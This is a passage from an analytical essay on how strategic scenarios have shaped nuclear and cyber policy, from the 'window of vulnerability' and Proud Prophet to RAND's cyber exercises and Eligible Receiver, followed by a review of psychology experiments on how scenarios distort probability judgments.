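In the late 1970s, a scenario of a Soviet strike on American land-based missiles became a central argument in American politics. Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, was among the best-known people who used it. In the scenario, the Soviet Union destroys most of the missiles in their underground silos with only part of its own force. The American president still has submarines, but their missiles are only accurate enough to hit large targets such as cities. If the president attacks Soviet cities, the Soviet Union will destroy American ones, so the president gives in. Ronald Reagan warned of a "window of vulnerability" that would last until the United States could fix the problem.

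On paper, the Soviet Union's largest missiles, the SS-18s, could carry enough warheads to aim two at every American missile silo. The United States had 1,054 silos, so this would take 2,108 warheads. The Soviet Union was deploying 308 SS-18s, each of which could carry up to ten warheads, for a total of up to 3,080.

The result then depended on accuracy. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads are expected to land. If a warhead must land within a distance *R* of a silo to destroy it, the usual formula for the chance of a kill is 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²). When the CEP equals *R*, the chance is 50 per cent. Halving the CEP raises the chance to 94 per cent, so better guidance can make silos much more vulnerable.

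Suppose, for illustration, that an accurate warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo and that 80 per cent of warheads work. Each warhead then has a 72 per cent chance of success. Changing one assumption at a time has a large effect on the outcome of a two-warhead attack:

| Assumption | Chance that a silo survives | Silos left |
|---|---|---|
| The two warheads succeed or fail independently | 8% | 83 |
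| The first explosion halves the second warhead's chance of success | 18% | 189 |
| A shared aiming error cuts each warhead's chance to 40% | 36% | 379 |

Critics raised both of these problems. An explosion can destroy or deflect the next warhead with blast, radiation and debris, an effect known as fratricide. The CEP measures only how widely warheads scatter around their average landing point. If that point is off target, for example because winds or gravity along an untested route over the Arctic differ from those on the test range, all the warheads may miss in the same direction. Soviet planners could not have tested an attack by hundreds of missiles at once, so they could not have known which row of the table applied.

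The political part of the scenario was even weaker. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that a strike on the silos would kill between 2 million and 20 million Americans, mainly through fallout. Soviet leaders would have had to bet that a president who still controlled thousands of warheads on submarines would surrender after those deaths, and that the president would not launch the land-based missiles during the half hour before the Soviet warheads arrived.

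The scenario nevertheless affected real plans. Jimmy Carter's administration proposed moving 200 new MX missiles, each with ten warheads, among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. Reagan cancelled the shelters, and Congress rejected his alternative. In 1983 Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, to find a solution.

The Scowcroft Commission accepted that American silos were becoming vulnerable but argued that officials had to judge the land-based missiles, bombers and submarines together. The Soviet Union, it argued, would have trouble timing an attack on both silos and bomber bases. Soviet submarine missiles could reach the bomber bases quickly but were too inaccurate to destroy silos, while the accurate Soviet land-based missiles took about half an hour to arrive. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the explosions at the bomber bases would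 give the United States unmistakable evidence of an attack while its silos were still intact. If it delayed the submarine missiles so that both arrived together, the bombers would have time to take off.

The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, which had been considered too dangerous a place for them. For the longer term, it favoured a small missile with a single warhead. An attacker that uses two warheads to destroy an MX eliminates ten warheads, but using two against the small missile eliminates only one. Single-warhead missiles therefore make a first strike less attractive, even if every silo remains vulnerable.

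Later evidence supported the doubters. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig used Soviet records to argue that the missiles were less accurate than American analysts had believed and that the Soviet Union could not have carried out the strike. Former Soviet officials described extensive preparations to launch on warning or retaliate after an attack. They also said the weapons industry had more influence than the General Staff over how many weapons the country built. American analysts had inferred a war plan partly from the size of the missile force, but the force was that large partly because building more missiles served the weapons industry.

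The window of vulnerability scenario and the air-base study both described a Soviet surprise attack on American weapons. In the air-base study, Wohlstetter's team varied the attack and compared complete forces, including their costs, but the window of vulnerability scenario concentrated on one kind of weapon and needed several favourable assumptions to hold at once. Blue's analysts could make the same mistake if they studied the tracking system alone and forgot that Blue's leaders have other sensors and weapons and can choose to wait.

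### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the Pentagon began Proud Prophet, a secret game about a war between NATO and the Soviet Union. Several hundred people took part, and Schelling directed the control team that judged the results of their moves. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* describes 12 days of round-the-clock play over seven weeks. Caspar Weinberger, the U.S. defense secretary, and General John Vessey, the highest-ranking U.S. officer, made the main American decisions through stand-ins so that the players would not know the two men were involved.

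In the game, Soviet forces attacked Western Europe, and NATO fired small nuclear artillery shells to stop a breakthrough. The Soviet side replied in kind. Both sides used a hotline to explain themselves, but neither believed the other. They moved on to larger weapons and then to strategic strikes on military targets, which also hit cities. Finally, Weinberger ordered an all-out nuclear attack, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

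The public evidence for this account is uneven:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Each side found signals hard to read that the other thought clear | The official after-action report |
| The order of the moves | Phillip Karber, who helped create the game, and the journalist William Langewiesche |
| Weinberger and Vessey rejected launching on warning and early nuclear use because of the game | The political scientist Paul Bracken, who was the game's chronicler |

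The Pentagon has released the after-action report, but the public version is heavily redacted and omits the findings and their implications for policy. War Room relies on an interview that Karber gave in 2022, almost forty years after the game. As Weinberger's stand-in, he knew a great deal about what happened but was not a detached observer. His account may be accurate, but readers cannot check the most famous parts of it against the official record.

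Bracken's claim about policy is the hardest to assess. He says the two leaders immediately threw out many existing concepts. Yet NATO's official strategy, which allowed first use of nuclear weapons, stayed in force until 1991, and the United States kept the option of launching before enemy warheads landed. Weinberger may have privately lost faith in these ideas without changing official policy.

The game's evidence about Soviet behaviour is also weaker than it first appears, because American officials and intelligence analysts played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The American side expected Soviet leaders to accept a ceasefire after limited nuclear strikes, but the Soviet side retaliated massively. War Room concludes that the American side had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, but the game cannot show which group of Americans understood it better.

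The game was more informative as a test of NATO's own plans. Weinberger followed the existing doctrine from conventional defence to limited nuclear use and then to a general nuclear response. If each step fails to stop the war and the doctrine offers only a larger step, the plan leads to disaster without anyone wanting it. According to the after-action report, signals that one side thinks are clear are "hard for the other side to understand, even in a game," which also supports Schelling's case for using two independent sides.

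War Room adds that later games had similar outcomes, which makes Proud Prophet's ending less likely to be a fluke. But some of the examples War Room gives are much milder. A 2022 CNAS game about Taiwan pointed to a risk of nuclear use, possibly limited, rather than a general nuclear war. Counting every game that shows such a risk as confirmation of Proud Prophet would hide the differences that strategists most need to explain.

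### Scenarios for two nuclear rivals

American planners now have to deter Russia and China at the same time, a problem Wohlstetter did not have. According to *Understanding the Two Nuclear Peer Debate* (Mount, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025), the Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had a little over 200 warheads and would at least double that number. Two years later it projected that China would have about 1,500 by 2035, and this projection transformed the American debate about nuclear weapons.

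Strategists are using scenarios again. Krepinevich's *Lighting the Path Ahead* uses them to assess how well American nuclear forces might perform between 2035 and 2045. CNAS's *Charting the New Nuclear Age* (2026) offers scenarios for the "two-nuclear-peer challenge".

The older cases suggest that a scenario in which Russia and China attack together should explain why each would trust the other to take part, and should separate the number of weapons from what they can do. In 1956, RAND argued that matching the Soviet Union plane for plane was irrelevant to deterrence, which depended on how much of the American force would survive an attack. By that reasoning, China's buildup does not automatically require an equal American increase. The buildup matters more if the United States wants to be able to destroy both rivals' weapons, or if the two together could destroy forces that neither could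 destroy alone. A useful set of scenarios would test several American forces against each possibility, and repeat the tests assuming China builds far fewer than 1,500 warheads.

### Jacobsen's 72-minute war

The best-known recent scenario was written for the general public. In *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024), the journalist Annie Jacobsen describes a war that begins with a surprise North Korean attack and destroys much of the world in 72 minutes. One missile heads for Washington and another hits a nuclear power station in California. The president orders a large counterattack before the first warhead reaches the capital. Some of the American missiles fly over Russia on their way to North Korea. Russian leaders think the missiles are aimed at Russia and launch their own, and the United States retaliates.

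Jacobsen's book draws on public documents and interviews with former officials. Some of its most alarming elements are real, including the president's sole authority to order a launch and the few minutes available to decide. The book makes these procedures easier to understand than most official accounts do.

Critics in the nuclear policy field have focused on the decisions in Jacobsen's scenario. North Korea's leader starts a war that will certainly destroy his country, and Jacobsen gives him no convincing reason to do so. The United States could answer North Korea with submarines or bombers, without sending missiles over Russia. Even if North Korea's missiles were certain to hit, the president could wait, since a few explosions would not destroy the American submarines. The scenario also depends on Russia misreading the attack and launching at once. Defenders of the book can reply that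 governments have made bad decisions before, and that people prepare for fires without knowing who will start them. Those are good reasons to study a surprise attack, but they do not explain why every later decision has to be the worst available.

The book's realistic detail adds to the difficulty, because a vivid account can make an event seem more likely. Accurate timings, weapons and telephone procedures support the claim that a war *could* move this fast, but not the claim that leaders would make these choices. Jacobsen could have separated these claims by writing a second version in which the president waits for the first explosion before responding. If the war then stayed between the United States and North Korea, readers would learn that the global catastrophe depended on an American decision to launch early, which the US government could change without knowing North Korea's intentions.

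## What scenarios did in cyber strategy

Strategists wrote scenarios about attacks on computers before anyone had much experience of such attacks, and they are now doing the same for attacks on military AI. Thirty years after the early cyber scenarios, analysts can compare them with what attackers did and how governments responded.

### The Day After in Cyberspace

In January 1995 the Pentagon set up a board on what it then called information warfare and asked RAND to identify the decisions it would have to make. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, describe the exercise they ran six times in the first half of 1995. More than 170 people took part, including four-star officers and company executives. In groups of eight to ten, they played advisers to the president and revised a draft memo of options before an imaginary meeting.

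| Step | Date in the story | What the players learn | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day of | May 2000 | Iran threatens Saudi Arabia. Telephones fail in Oregon and northern California, a Saudi refinery explodes, and a train crash in Maryland kills more than 60 people | How to protect the deployment of American troops, and whether to use cyberattacks against Iran |
| The day after | Later that month | An airliner crashes in Chicago, a coup begins in Saudi Arabia, and corrupt data appear in the database that schedules the deployment | Whether to accept Russian mediation, and which Iranian networks to attack |
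| The day before | Autumn 1995 | The players return to the present | Who should assess such risks, give warning and protect essential networks |

The return to the present is the most useful part of the method. Players choose a policy for their own time, which can be a good one even if the imagined war never happens. But they choose it while the problems of an imagined disaster are still fresh in their minds, as RAND intended. Groups almost always became more worried as they played. No group discussed the policy questions without first playing the crisis, so nobody can tell how much the story changed the groups' advice.

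RAND also made the scenario more alarming than it expected reality to be. Molander and colleagues admit that they deliberately packed the most severe threats they had found into a short period. The exercise could therefore show what the government would lack if these attacks came together, but not whether that would happen.

The draft memo left room for disagreement, since most of its policy questions included the option of doing nothing for now. Many players liked the idea of a protected "minimum" network that would keep the country running. RAND summed up their view by quoting one player, who said, "We don't know what it is, but we must have it." One team thought such a network was neither feasible nor affordable. Another thought the country could tolerate some weaknesses, partly because its networks were widely distributed.

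The exercise avoided the question of nuclear escalation, which matters most for strategic stability. RAND had considered a Chinese attack on Taiwan but preferred the Gulf, partly because the Chinese case had an "inescapable large nuclear shadow". In one event that resembles Blue's problem, a computer worm appears in American JSTARS aircraft, which use radar to track vehicles on the ground. The worm gets only one sentence in the story, and the memo has no question for the players about whether they would still trust what the aircraft report.

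RAND was right that victims would struggle to identify an attacker. In the story, the head of the CIA cannot tell how much of the damage is Iran's work, and American opponents of the war are also suspects. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders entered 11 American military systems through computers in the United Arab Emirates. They turned out to be two young hackers in California, directed by a teenager in Israel, as CIA director George Tenet testified in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Attack* (1998). Blue's grid includes an "unknown" attacker because attackers can be hard to identify.

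### Eligible Receiver

In June 1997 the Pentagon tested an attack scenario by letting a National Security Agency (NSA) team break into its networks without warning the people who ran them. According to *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016), the 25 attackers could use only commercially available equipment and software. The planners had set aside two weeks for the exercise, called Eligible Receiver, but the team needed only four days. On the first day it entered the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in a war. Many computers had no password, and others had passwords such as "12345". When the team had trouble getting into one office's server, a member phoned the office, pretended to be from technical support, and got the password.

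The team also altered messages and sent false ones. One officer wrote to his commander, "I don't trust my command-control." This is better evidence about trust than what players say in a tabletop exercise, because the officer did not know the attack was a test, but it does not show what he would have done in a nuclear crisis. The only person who responded effectively was a technical officer in a Marine unit, who noticed something odd and took a server offline. Blue could not take its tracking system offline as easily, because its leaders would then be unable to track Red's missiles.

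Only part of the exercise was a real test. The attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines took place on paper and relied on earlier analyses of how easy they would be. In *Eligible Receiver 97*, Martelle (2018) used declassified documents to show that the exercise also included terrorist attacks and a ship hijacked by role-players. Yet a year after the exercise, the NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan, told senators that it had shown what could be done to national infrastructure as well as to military networks. He also suggested that the definition of weapons of mass destruction might include threats to information infrastructure. The break-ins could not support his claim about national infrastructure. When a scenario combines tests with assumptions, its writers should state which results came from each.

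Tenet had better evidence of how often attacks succeed. In 1995 a Pentagon organization attacked the Defense Department's own systems 38,000 times, and 65 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

Eligible Receiver had clear effects on policy. At a briefing on the results, the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, asked who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody knew. In December 1998 the Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its networks, which later became US Cyber Command. According to slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the 1998 intrusions confirmed the exercise's findings, including the lack of an effective warning system. RAND's players had already urged the White House in 1995 to put someone in charge. Officials may have found real evidence, such as a list of their own passwords, more persuasive than the imagined train crash in RAND's game.

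### Cyber Pearl Harbor and cyber-doom

Officials often describe the worst case as an "electronic" or "cyber" Pearl Harbor, a surprise computer attack that cripples a country. Minihan accepted the phrase in 1998, and Defense Secretary Leon Panetta used it in 2012. Sceptics objected early on. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, pointed out that the menacing scenarios had not come true.

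In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson (2011) made the most developed criticism of what he calls cyber-doom scenarios, which begin with an attack on essential services and end with the collapse of the economy, society or even civilization. In one by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, an attack destroys or seriously disrupts all American infrastructure in 15 minutes and kills thousands of people. Real attacks have sometimes prompted similar language. After the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, the speaker of its parliament compared them to a nuclear explosion, but a scientist at NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn later described their immediate effects as minimal or nonexistent.

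Lawson accepts, for the sake of argument, that hackers could cause mass disruption. He rejects the claim that infrastructure failure would then lead to social collapse, because research on past failures does not support it. He compares this claim to air-power theory in the 1920s, when writers such as Basil Liddell Hart argued that modern states were so interdependent that a sudden blow from the air could paralyse them.

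The Second World War tested that theory. German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944 while Allied bombing grew heavier. Attacks on fuel plants and railways eventually crippled the German economy, but only after months of repeated raids. The effects of large blackouts have also varied with circumstances. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, with little disorder. A blackout in New York in 1977 led to widespread looting, but the city recovered. A scenario in which society collapses therefore has to explain how the attacker keeps services down for long enough and why people fail to repair them or help each other.

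A scenario about military AI can contain a similar mistake if it assumes that leaders panic once a system fails. But the evidence from bombing and blackouts doesn't settle whether leaders would panic, because a society can stay calm while a few people with authority over nuclear weapons make a terrible decision.

Lawson also thinks that cyber-doom scenarios lead to bad policy, because they encourage governments to centralize and militarize security instead of making networks resilient. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) adds that such language helps Russia by making Western countries look vulnerable. Cyber-doom scenarios can also draw attention to the wrong threat. Lawson's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019) argues that Russia's interference in the 2016 American election looked little like what years of these scenarios had led people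 to expect. That criticism applies less to RAND, whose 1995 story included online political campaigns and whose report warned about the manipulation of public opinion.

Defenders of the scenarios can reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far proves little. If the chance of one were 10 per cent a year, there would be about a 4 per cent chance of going 30 years without one (0.9³⁰). At 2 per cent a year, that would rise to about 55 per cent (0.98³⁰). The record is therefore evidence against the most alarming estimates, but it does not rule out a serious risk. Most years in that record also lacked the conditions that worry strategists. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, argues that we can learn nothing about the effects of cyber operations during a crisis from their failure to cause escalation in ordinary rivalry.

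This reply is reasonable, but people could use it to defend almost any disaster story. It also does not answer Lawson's main point, since there is plenty of evidence about how societies cope with failed infrastructure. A scenario writer who relies on this reply should say what evidence would count against the scenario.

### Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave strategists a real war to compare with their scenarios. That month, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) described a baseline set of Russian cyber risks and a "most dangerous" set. The "most dangerous" set went beyond observed trends but was still based on an assessment of Russia's capabilities and intentions. It included the possibility that Russia would use cyber operations to find targets for its weapons.

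Some of the danger was real. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. The security company Mandiant reported that hackers cut power in part of Ukraine during missile strikes in October 2022. In December 2023 an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off about 24 million customers, many for days. Ukraine's security service said in January 2024 that Russia had hacked two surveillance cameras in Kyiv to help aim its missiles, so Carnegie's example came true on a small scale.

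None of these attacks made Ukraine's government or society collapse, and Russian missiles and drones did far more damage to the power grid. More recent evidence from outside Ukraine is similar. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, reported that cyberattacks hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heating plant in December 2025, but power and heat stayed on.

The satellite attack also affected Germany, which was outside the war. Operators there lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept producing electricity. A scenario writer could easily have turned this into inadvertent escalation between Russia and NATO, but neither the attack nor the missile explosion in Poland later that year led to a military response.

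Ukraine is a limited test because it had spent years preparing for Russian cyberattacks, received a lot of foreign help, and has no nuclear weapons. The war shows that a prepared country can keep working under sustained cyberattack, but it provides little evidence of how leaders would react if an intruder got into the systems they use to track an enemy's nuclear missiles.

### Restraint in Naval War College games

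In American wargames, decision-makers have been surprisingly reluctant to use cyberweapons during a crisis, Schneider reports in *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*. Schneider, then at the US Naval War College, reviewed the strategic games the college held from 2011 to 2016. In most of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun. They also seldom responded with military force to cyberattacks on the United States.

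Restraint in using cyberweapons and restraint in responding to them can have different causes. Players may hold back their own cyberweapons because they fear escalation, and ignore an enemy's because the damage seems less real than damage from a bomb. A companion brief to RAND's report, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996), suggested that leaders might also respond very cautiously if they could not tell an attack from an accident.

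Players do not always hold back. In the game by Schneider and colleagues, most teams with access to an enemy's nuclear command used that access once the enemy had invaded. The Naval War College games differed from each other in many ways, so they cannot show which feature of a cyberattack made players cautious.

The finding about responses gives Blue's analysts a reason to doubt any scenario in which Blue strikes Red only to punish it for the poisoning. It is less useful for judging whether Blue would send aircraft to look for missing trucks. Leaders can ignore a blackout and still understand their military situation, but if they doubt the tracking picture, they may act to find out what is going on.

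### Secrets that cannot serve as threats

In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue that people routinely exaggerate how well cyberwar can substitute for weapons of mass destruction, but they make an exception for secret attacks on an enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) during a nuclear crisis. A state can show an opponent its nuclear weapons to make clear how much damage a war would do. But if it reveals that it has broken into the opponent's NC3, the opponent can fix the vulnerability. They conclude that cyber operations are more useful when carried out than when threatened, while nuclear weapons are more useful as threats.

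The secrecy is dangerous because the two sides estimate their chances from different information. The intruder may take more risks because it expects to disable the other side's weapons, while the other side still trusts those weapons and sees no reason to give way. According to Lawfare's *Digital Strangelove*, the problem is worst for operations meant to destroy or disable nuclear forces, since states must prepare them long in advance and in strict secrecy.

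Some historical evidence suggests that such secrets lose their value once known. In the 1980s East German intelligence learned about Canopy Wing, an American programme to disrupt Soviet military communications, and the Soviet side reportedly took countermeasures.

The argument changes one of Blue's six cases. In the hidden-trucks case, Red stays calm because it knows its missiles are safe, but Blue does not know this. Suppose each side estimates the chance that enough of Red's missiles would survive an attack by Blue to strike back:

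| Situation | Blue's estimate | Red's estimate | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's tracking works, and both sides know it | 20% | 20% | Red is afraid and may give way or fire early |
| Red secretly hides its trucks | 20% | 90% | Neither side sees a reason to give way |
| Red reveals the trick, and Blue repairs its system | 20% | 20% | Red has lost its protection |

In the second row, Red is less likely to fire early, but Blue may push harder at the border because it thinks it could destroy Red's missiles. The writer can keep the calm ending only by explaining why Blue remains cautious. For example, Blue's leaders might consider even a 20 per cent chance of retaliation unacceptable.

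The argument carries over less well to data poisoning. A software flaw may be useless to an attacker once the defender fixes it, but Blue may be unable to prove that its retrained system is clean. If the attacker wants Blue to distrust its tracking picture, revealing the attack could help. A third party could also falsely claim to have poisoned the data. Blue's analysts should therefore distinguish attackers who need secrecy from attackers who benefit from discovery.

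### A false warning, worked through

*The Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Wan, Kastelic and Krabill, 2021), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines escalation scenarios in light of states' doctrines, forces and cyber capabilities. In June 2017, former officials, military leaders and nuclear experts convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) analysed four plausible cyber threats to nuclear weapons. In these scenarios, an attacker causes a false warning during a crisis, disrupts communications, plants malicious code in weapons through the supply chain, or helps thieves steal a weapon.

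The false warning corresponds to Blue's false-launch case, in which a third party breaks into the early-warning system. Blue's analysts can fill in NTI's outline with their own assumptions:

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | False data from the intruder make Blue's satellite warning system show five missiles leaving Red |
| 2 | Duty officers inform Blue's leaders |
| 5 | Blue's radars should now be able to see the missiles, but they show nothing |
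| 7 | Blue's leaders have their last chance to launch before the missiles would land |
| 12 | The missiles would land |

At minute 7, the scenario is dangerous only if Blue's doctrine allows it to launch before an enemy warhead has landed. Otherwise, Blue's leaders wait five more minutes and learn that the warning was false.

The radars should calm Blue's leaders, as they did the American officers who checked a false alarm in 1979. But the leaders may suspect that someone has blinded the radars. Suppose they start with a 1 per cent chance that Red is attacking. They think the satellites would show a real attack 99 per cent of the time and a false one 0.1 per cent of the time. The satellite warning then raises the chance of a real attack to about 91 per cent, since 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91. What the blank radars do to that figure depends on whom the leaders suspect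 of what:

| What the leaders assume | Chance of a real attack after the satellite warning | Chance after the radars show nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tampered with either system, and the radars would miss 1% of real attacks | 91% | 9% |
| Someone may have blinded the radars, which would miss 50% of real attacks | 91% | 83% |
| Someone may have tampered with both, and the satellites would also show a false attack 10% of the time | 9% | 5% |

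All the probabilities are invented, but they show that doubting only the radars is far more dangerous than doubting both systems. An intruder who could blind the radars could also have faked the satellite warning. Leaders with five minutes to decide might not think of that unless someone had prepared them.

AI could make the mistake harder to notice. If Blue's software merges the satellite and radar data into one estimate, its leaders may see "83 per cent" without learning that the radars show nothing. The figure depends on how much weight the software gives each sensor, so an intruder might be able to change it by altering those weights, without faking any missiles. Blue could reduce the danger by showing the radar readings separately, and its analysts could play the scenario with and without the separate readings to see whether the leaders decide differently.

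## What experiments show about how scenarios help and mislead judgment

Blue's analysts used explicit probabilities to work through the false-warning case, but most readers of a scenario never do such arithmetic. They judge how likely the events are partly by how well the story holds together. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that details that make a story convincing can also make it seem more probable than it is.

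### The conjunction fallacy

Under the conjunction rule of probability, two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each one happens. A scenario with many steps therefore can't be more likely than any one of its steps. The chance that someone poisons Blue's data *and* Red readies its missiles is at most the chance that Red readies its missiles for any reason.

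In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. They tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would also suspend relations that year. They also gave the forecasters a question about oil and 245 students a question about a flood.

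| Outcome | Cause added in the longer version | Who answered | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A break in US-Soviet relations | A Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| A 30% fall in American oil consumption | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A North American flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

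The estimates are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high guesses than ordinary averages are. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it natural to ask how likely a break would be *if* there were an invasion. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate for the two events together.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The people who read only about the break may not have thought of Poland, and the longer question may have reminded the others of a real danger. The two sets of estimates are inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which was wrong. If 0.47 per cent was about right, then 0.14 per cent was far too low and the story improved the forecast. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is almost no evidence about probabilities this small. Someone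 who reads a single detailed scenario likewise can't tell whether the detail has corrected an oversight or only made a better story.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more probable. Students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. They ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" as more probable than "killed one of his employees", although he could have killed the employee for some other reason. This is a problem for scenario writers, who need to give a reason for each step so that critics have something to check. Each reason makes the scenario more specific and therefore less likely. For example, Blue sending aircraft because its leaders fear losing sight of Red's missiles is less likely than Blue sending aircraft for any reason, but it will probably sound more likely.

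Tversky and Kahneman also point out that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Scenarios of the border crisis therefore tend to neglect peace, which could come about in many such ways. A technician might trace the records, a radar might contradict the tracking picture, a general might object, or an aircraft might have engine trouble. None of these is very likely or makes much of a story, so a writer can cover the war in one scenario but would need dozens to cover the ways it might be avoided.

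Readers can check themselves by crossing out a detail. If the scenario now seems *less* likely, the detail was doing something it should not. There is also a tested remedy. In a question about a health survey, 65 per cent of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The error became less common when the researchers changed the question:

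| Change to the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Students first estimate the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| Students give numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages | 25% |
| Both | 11% |

It is uncertain how well this would work for wars. A student can picture 100 men and sort them by age, but nobody has seen 100 crises between Blue and Red. Tversky and Kahneman had much less success reducing the same error in a question about a woman's personality. They still thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but they warned against using them as the main way to estimate that probability.

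### Imagining an event

A story may make an event seem more likely even if it gives no reasons. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did those who imagined Ford winning. In another experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a former champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the records they predicted for the team.

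Some students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily (the availability heuristic), whether or not they have found causes for it. But each group had so few students that the experiments could have missed a modest effect of explaining, and the forecasters in Istanbul do seem to have responded to causes.

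Later work showed that imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine having an invented disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who imagined vague and unfamiliar symptoms thought they were less likely to. If the same holds for military scenarios, readers will overestimate the likelihood of attacks they can easily picture, such as a false missile launch on a screen, and underestimate that of a slow change in a database, which is closer to what Blue faces.

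Imagining may affect choices as well as beliefs. *Imagine Before You Decide* (2025) reports six studies in which people became slightly more likely to choose an option after imagining it. The options included snacks, online videos and personal decisions. The researchers warn that imagining a bad option might also draw people to it. If Blue's leaders rehearsed a crisis in which they send armed aircraft, they might then be more likely to send them in a real one. However, the researchers do not know whether the effect persists when people imagine several options, as a leader who rehearsed two endings would, or someone else's future, as most readers of a scenario do.

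Readers show this bias when they rate an event as more likely after reading a scenario that contains no new facts. To notice the change, they have to write down an estimate beforehand. They can then look for reasons why the event might not happen. In a 1980 experiment by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people became less overconfident about their answers to general-knowledge questions when they had to write down reasons those answers might be wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this method on readers of war scenarios.

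### Probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent

Writers often try to correct for a single vivid story by adding others. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found that adding scenarios can also distort judgment. In research for his 2005 book, he had experts work through different futures for countries they studied, including one in which Quebec left Canada. After the experts had explored detailed routes to each future, their probabilities for the possible futures added up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one had to be too high.

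According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock compared "foxes", who are self-critical and draw on many ideas, with "hedgehogs", who hold firmly to one doctrine. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, who predicted too much change. But the scenario exercise upset the foxes' judgment more, because their open-mindedness let them see merit in too many stories at once.

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found something similar when experts thought about the past. Experts with strong theoretical commitments tended to reject the idea that history could easily have gone another way. When the researchers encouraged them to imagine particular alternatives, many were surprised to find some plausible, which is a benefit scenario writers hope for. But the more effort experts put into exploring alternatives, the greater the risk that they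 assigned too much probability to too many of them.

Something like this could easily happen to Blue's analysts. Suppose one of them thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that Blue's leaders will keep their forces where they are and a 15 per cent chance that they will do something else. The analyst then reads three scenarios and rates each separately:

| Blue's first move | Before the scenarios | After the scenarios |
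|---|---|---|
| Keep its forces where they are | 85% | 80% |
| Send armed aircraft to search | 15% for these three together | 20% |
| Raise the nuclear alert | | 15% |
| Strike | | 10% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **125%** |

The analyst's estimate of the chance of a move other than waiting has risen from 15 to 45 per cent, while the estimate for waiting has barely fallen. The analyst may not notice the problem, because each figure looks reasonable by itself. A reader can find it by adding up the figures for outcomes that cover every possibility without overlapping. Dividing each figure by 1.25 would bring the total to 100 per cent, but the chance of a move other than waiting would still be 36 per cent, more than twice the analyst's estimate before reading the three stories. It is better to work out which figure should fall, and why. Forecasting courses teach people to keep such totals at 100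 per cent, but only alongside other lessons, so the effect of this lesson alone is unknown.

### Evidence that scenarios improve judgment

People are usually too sure of their forecasts. When they give a range they are 90 per cent certain contains the right answer, the answer falls outside it far more often than one time in ten. In experiments Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, working with scenarios led people to give wider ranges. Schoemaker argued that scenarios counteract overconfidence through another bias, the conjunction fallacy, which makes unfamiliar futures seem more likely.

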